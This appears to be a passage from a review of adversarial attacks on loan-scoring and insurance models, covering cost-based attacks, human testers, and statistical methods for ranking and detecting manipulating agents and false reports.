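Only 13 studies enforced all three kinds of validity rule: which features can change, which values each may take, and which relations must hold. The last row matters most for separating manipulation from improvement. If an attack raises a borrower's income and the model approves the loan, the approval is a mistake only if the income is false or makes no difference to repayment. Some researchers argue that an attacker who gets what they want is a threat even if the correct answer changes. That may be reasonable for someone breaking into a computer network, but a lender has no reason to stop people from becoming creditworthy.

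None of the loan experiments described above measured whether successful changes depended on interactions. A tester could check this by undoing the changes in each successful attack one at a time, then calculating the mixed differences for those that remain necessary.

### Small distances and real costs

Of the 53 studies, 34 used a mathematical distance as part of the attack's objective, a practice that comes from research on images. Distance is a sensible measure for images because a small change to every pixel is hard to see. For a loan application, it is a poor measure of how much money or effort a change would take.

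Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled each numerical feature to run from 0 to 1 and let FGSM and PGD change it by 0.1. Incomes in the raw data go up to about $8.7 million. The researchers removed implausible values before rescaling, but even if the highest remaining income were $1 million, a change of 0.1 would be $100,000, which is more than the average income of about $74,000. For credit utilization, the same change might be only 10 percentage points, which a borrower could achieve by paying off part of a card balance.

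An attack limited by distance can also miss cheap changes. A yes-or-no feature has to move by 1, so an attack with a distance limit of 0.1 can never change it. In the earlier lender example, an applicant can buy features A and B for 12 in total and get an approval worth 15. An attack with Zeng and colleagues' limit would miss this option, but might report a small overstatement of income that requires a forged payslip costing 20.

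The alternative is to give the program the price of each change and have it search for changes that bring approval for less than approval is worth. It would then accept the pair at 12 and reject the payslip at 20. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe several methods that partly do this. One assigns real-world costs to changes and searches for the cheapest way to change the decision. Another, by Cartella and colleagues, accounts for how likely a human inspector is to look at each feature. Only one of the 53 studies measured success by how much money the bank lost.

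The accuracy of a cost-based attack depends on its estimates of what each feature change costs, so a tester should rerun it with different estimates, as when ranking feature combinations. A distance budget also makes assumptions about cost, but they are harder to notice and correct.

### People as testers

People can find changes that a program's designer never thought of. In the "Beat the Machine" experiments, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked people to find cases that a model would get wrong and paid them more for bigger errors. Participants found more errors than standard checks did, especially errors where the model was confident. The errors also tended to form groups of similar cases. Dynabench, a platform launched several years later, applies a similar idea to language models by asking people to write text that the models get wrong.

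A lender could adapt this by giving testers a copy of the scoring model and a description of a rejected applicant, then paying whoever finds the cheapest way to get the applicant approved without making them a better borrower. Brokers and former loan officers would make good testers because they know which documents are easy to obtain and which ones staff actually check. Loan officers at the European bank were already testing its model in this way, and the bank bore the cost.

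Testers should be able to submit several changes at once, and the lender could pay extra for combinations that work even though each change fails on its own. Otherwise testers may spend most of their time on single features. People are slower than programs, so it makes sense for testers to find possible changes and their prices, then for a program to search the combinations.

### Ranking agents by their tendency to manipulate

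Once a model is in use, an organisation may want to know which brokers, insurers or other agents manipulate most. The agents with the highest reported figures are not necessarily the worst offenders. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, assume that each agent chooses the reported rate d of some feature, such as a diagnosis, to maximise

R(d) − λ × c(d − d*),

where d* is the true rate, R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating and λ measures how reluctant the agent is to manipulate. In their example, R(d) = d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so each agent reports d* + 1/(2λ). Suppose the agents are two health insurers:

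| | Insurer 1 (λ = 10) | Insurer 2 (λ = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| True rate among its own patients | 5% | 12% |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Rate it would report if the true rate were 12% | 17% | 13.7% |

Insurer 2 reports more illness because its patients are sicker, but Insurer 1 exaggerates three times as much. An outsider can't calculate λ from the reported rate without knowing the true rate. Chang and colleagues prove that the outsider can still rank the insurers by estimating what each would report for the same patients, as in the last row. The method learns how each insurer records patients with given characteristics and compares the predictions for similar patients. The same approach could rank brokers by how often they report a particular pair of features, not just a single feature.

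The ranking depends on strong assumptions. The data must include every relevant difference between the agents' patients, and agents must report the other characteristics truthfully. Each kind of patient must have some chance of belonging to any agent. All agents must face the same payments and the same cost function apart from λ. Above all, the method treats any remaining difference as manipulation, so an insurer whose doctors diagnose more carefully would appear to be cheating.

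Chang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 20 agents whose true ranking they knew. When the agents' populations differed substantially, auditing the seven agents that the best version ranked highest caught 86 percent of the five worst offenders on average. An anomaly detector caught 52 percent, and choosing seven at random would catch 35 percent. When the populations were alike, the anomaly detector did slightly better. When the populations differed most, ranking agents by how much they were paid did worse than chance.

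The evidence from real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues ranked US states by how readily providers in traditional Medicare diagnosed diabetes, using records for 37,893 people. They compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health system. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, whom other researchers suspect of upcoding. But only one of those five had a p-value below 0.05, and about five of 104 unrelated statistics would pass that test by chance. The result may help investigators decide where to look, but it does not show that the method found upcoding.

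### Estimating how many reports are false

An insurer's figures may also change because its patients' health changes. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) separates these changes from false reporting by looking at what a feature causes. A real illness leads to treatment and spending, but a false diagnosis code does not.

Suppose a condition really adds $1,000 a year to a patient's drug costs, according to data from a programme where nobody gains by reporting it. Among an insurer's patients, those with the diagnosis cost only $700 more than similar patients without it. If the true effect is the same for everyone, 30 percent of the diagnoses are false. In general,

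share of reports that are false = (τ′ − τ) / δ′.

Here τ is the effect that appears in the insurer's data, τ′ is the true effect for people like those with the reported feature, and δ′ is the true effect for people like those without it. If the insurer helps some patients avoid the illness, fewer people have it, but each real case still adds $1,000, so a real change in the feature doesn't count as false reporting.

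The method needs a dataset that nobody manipulated, in which the feature has the same effect as in the insurer's data. As with the ranking, the records must include everything that affects both the illness and its later cost. The method also assumes that agents report every real case and that the false reports are a random sample of the people without the illness.

False reports are unlikely to be random when the score contains interactions. An insurer that wanted to cheat would add a heart failure code to the records of patients who already had diabetes or lung disease, because the code is worth more for them. If heart failure also costs more to treat in those patients than in others, an estimate that assumes random false reports would be wrong.

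The feature must also strongly affect something measurable. If the difference τ′ − τ is off by $50, the estimate is off by 5 percentage points when the true effect is $1,000, but by 50 points when it is $100. Zapzalka and colleagues prove a related result about the estimator's variance and recommend using the outcome that the feature affects most. They report that the method did better than several alternatives, including an anomaly detector, on partly simulated and real Medicare data.

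This method detects false reports but not every kind of manipulation. An applicant who buys a real certificate and learns nothing still reports it truthfully. To detect this, a lender would have to check whether people with the certificate still repay as well as they did before it became an easy way to get approved.

### What unusual combinations can prove

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and the number with both A and B rises from 100 to 400. The lender can't tell the cause from the count alone. Applicants may have discovered that the pair earns approval, a business school may have started offering the certificate with help to register a company, or the lender's advertising may have reached a different group. Even if all 300 extra applicants were manipulating the model, a lender that accused everyone with the pair would be wrong about one in four.

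A sudden rise is stronger evidence of exploitation if it follows publication of the rule, if the new applications cluster just above the cut-off, and if they move when the lender changes the cut-off or the points. Worse repayment among people with the pair would strengthen the evidence further. All of this evidence is about a group, so the lender would still need documents or other checks to show that a particular person gave false information.

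Successful manipulation may also look normal. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, if the 792 who lacked A or B bought what was missing, every application would contain the pair, and an anomaly detector would find nothing unusual. An honest applicant who lacked one feature would then be the outlier. Chang and colleagues give the same reason for avoiding anomaly detection where manipulation is common or the changes are small.

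They also warn that organisations could use such rankings to make unfounded accusations, especially against people with little power to respond. They recommend first running a ranking alongside existing audits without acting on it. If the auditors also check a random sample of cases that the ranking did not flag, they can estimate how much manipulation it misses.
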